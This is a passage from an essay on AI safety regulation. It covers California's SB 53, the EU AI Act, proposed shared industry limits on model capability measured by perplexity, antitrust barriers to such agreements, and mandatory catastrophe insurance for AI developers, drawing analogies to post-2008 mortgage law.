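California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law names a capability at which a company must add safeguards or stop, so each company chooses its own thresholds. SB 53 does use numbers to set its scope, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and putting its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident.

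SB 53 makes those thresholds harder to ignore. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 14 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million a day. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes undeclared exceptions but lets a company loosen its thresholds if it discloses the change. It may also encourage vague promises, because a company can be penalized only for breaking commitments it has made.

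The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring, in Article 55, that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk evaluate them and mitigate that risk. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this raises minimum safety practices in a coordinated way. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it must define tiers of risk, decide in advance which risks they will accept, and hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable, but they still write the tiers themselves.

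After 2008, American mortgage law required lenders to check borrowers' income and also set numerical limits. The duty to check income has lasted, while regulators have replaced or loosened several of the limits. This is a reason to expect that duties to test AI models and keep the evidence will outlast any fixed capability limit, although one country's experience with mortgages is weak evidence for a forecast about AI.

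### Limits that all the companies share

If every company keeps to a common limit, none gains an advantage by loosening its own. The law Amodei proposed in November 2026 would add risk assessments, testing and auditing, and pacing of the most advanced models to the outside evaluators and speed limits described earlier. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need adequate safeguards before each step up.

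*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. Loosening them would be recalibration if that confidence rested on evidence, but competitors who all want to move faster could also become confident together without it.

Common limits need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one based partly on perplexity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). It gauges how well a model predicts text:

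perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N pieces of text before seeing it. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower figure. Two companies can compare their results if they use the same test text and divide it in the same way, which is more than they can say for their judgments about biological weapons. Perplexity also captures the growing efficiency of training, which a limit on computing power would miss, as a METR commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes.

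Anthropic's chief scientist responded by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026) objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies measure it after pretraining but before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The limit could therefore be gamed, and it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Lenders still bound by state laws after 2004 similarly shifted to risks that those laws did not cover.

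Models with downloadable weights offer a rough guide to how much progress a cap would still allow. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the scores of such models on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as the scores of the best ones. If this applied to the leading companies, 12 months of progress would take about 23 months under a cap. The 95 percent confidence interval is 35 to 75 percent, which corresponds to 34 to 16 months. The actual slowdown may be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the kinds of training it doesn't cover.

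Getting every leading developer to agree is another obstacle, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find out how hard this is. American antitrust law makes agreement harder. Felstead explains that cooperation on safety can raise concerns about restricting output, dividing markets and sharing sensitive information. A joint promise to hold back stronger models could look like a restriction on output. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies, so Felstead proposes legal safe harbors and clearer guidance from regulators. Companies could also adopt the same limit separately, which Kaplan describes as Pachocki's idea. This probably lowers the legal risk, but each company could drop the limit as easily as it adopted it.

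Another objection is that shared rules protect the companies that help write them. Suppose evaluators and security cost $300 million a year. A company with $30 billion in revenue would spend 1 percent of it, while one with $500 million would spend 60 percent. Exempting small companies, as SB 53 largely does, eases the burden, but the rules might then not cover a dangerous model built by one of them. A cap on capability lets slower companies catch up with the leaders, so the objection is more convincing against expensive compliance rules than against the cap.

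### Liability and insurance

For AI developers, as for lenders, liability is a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing $400 billion in damage. The expected harm is $400 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million. A safeguard that costs $120 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $200 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $10 million, so a developer that cares only about profit won't buy it. If the law required insurance for the full $400 billion and the insurer charged the expected loss, the safeguard would cut the yearly premium by $200 million, which is more than it costs.

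The example works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard halves the risk. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and the developer has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer now pays for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risk to win market share and encouraged customers to treat safety requirements as a formality or hide information.

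Underpriced insurance against AI catastrophes would be hard to detect. If five developers each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be about a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. An insurer that put the risk at 0.01 percent would charge a tenth of the proper premium, win the business and probably look right for a decade. Rating agencies that required too little credit enhancement also won business and looked right while house prices rose.

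Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favors a narrow legal mandate for insurance. It would cover only catastrophic risks, bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, and encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Developers could not shop around for an insurer that rated their risk lower, and each would have a financial interest in the others' safety. But S&P's mortgage business shows that a secure market position can also lead a firm to neglect its models. A mutual would also be owned by the developers it judged, so its managers would need protection from being dismissed for being too strict.
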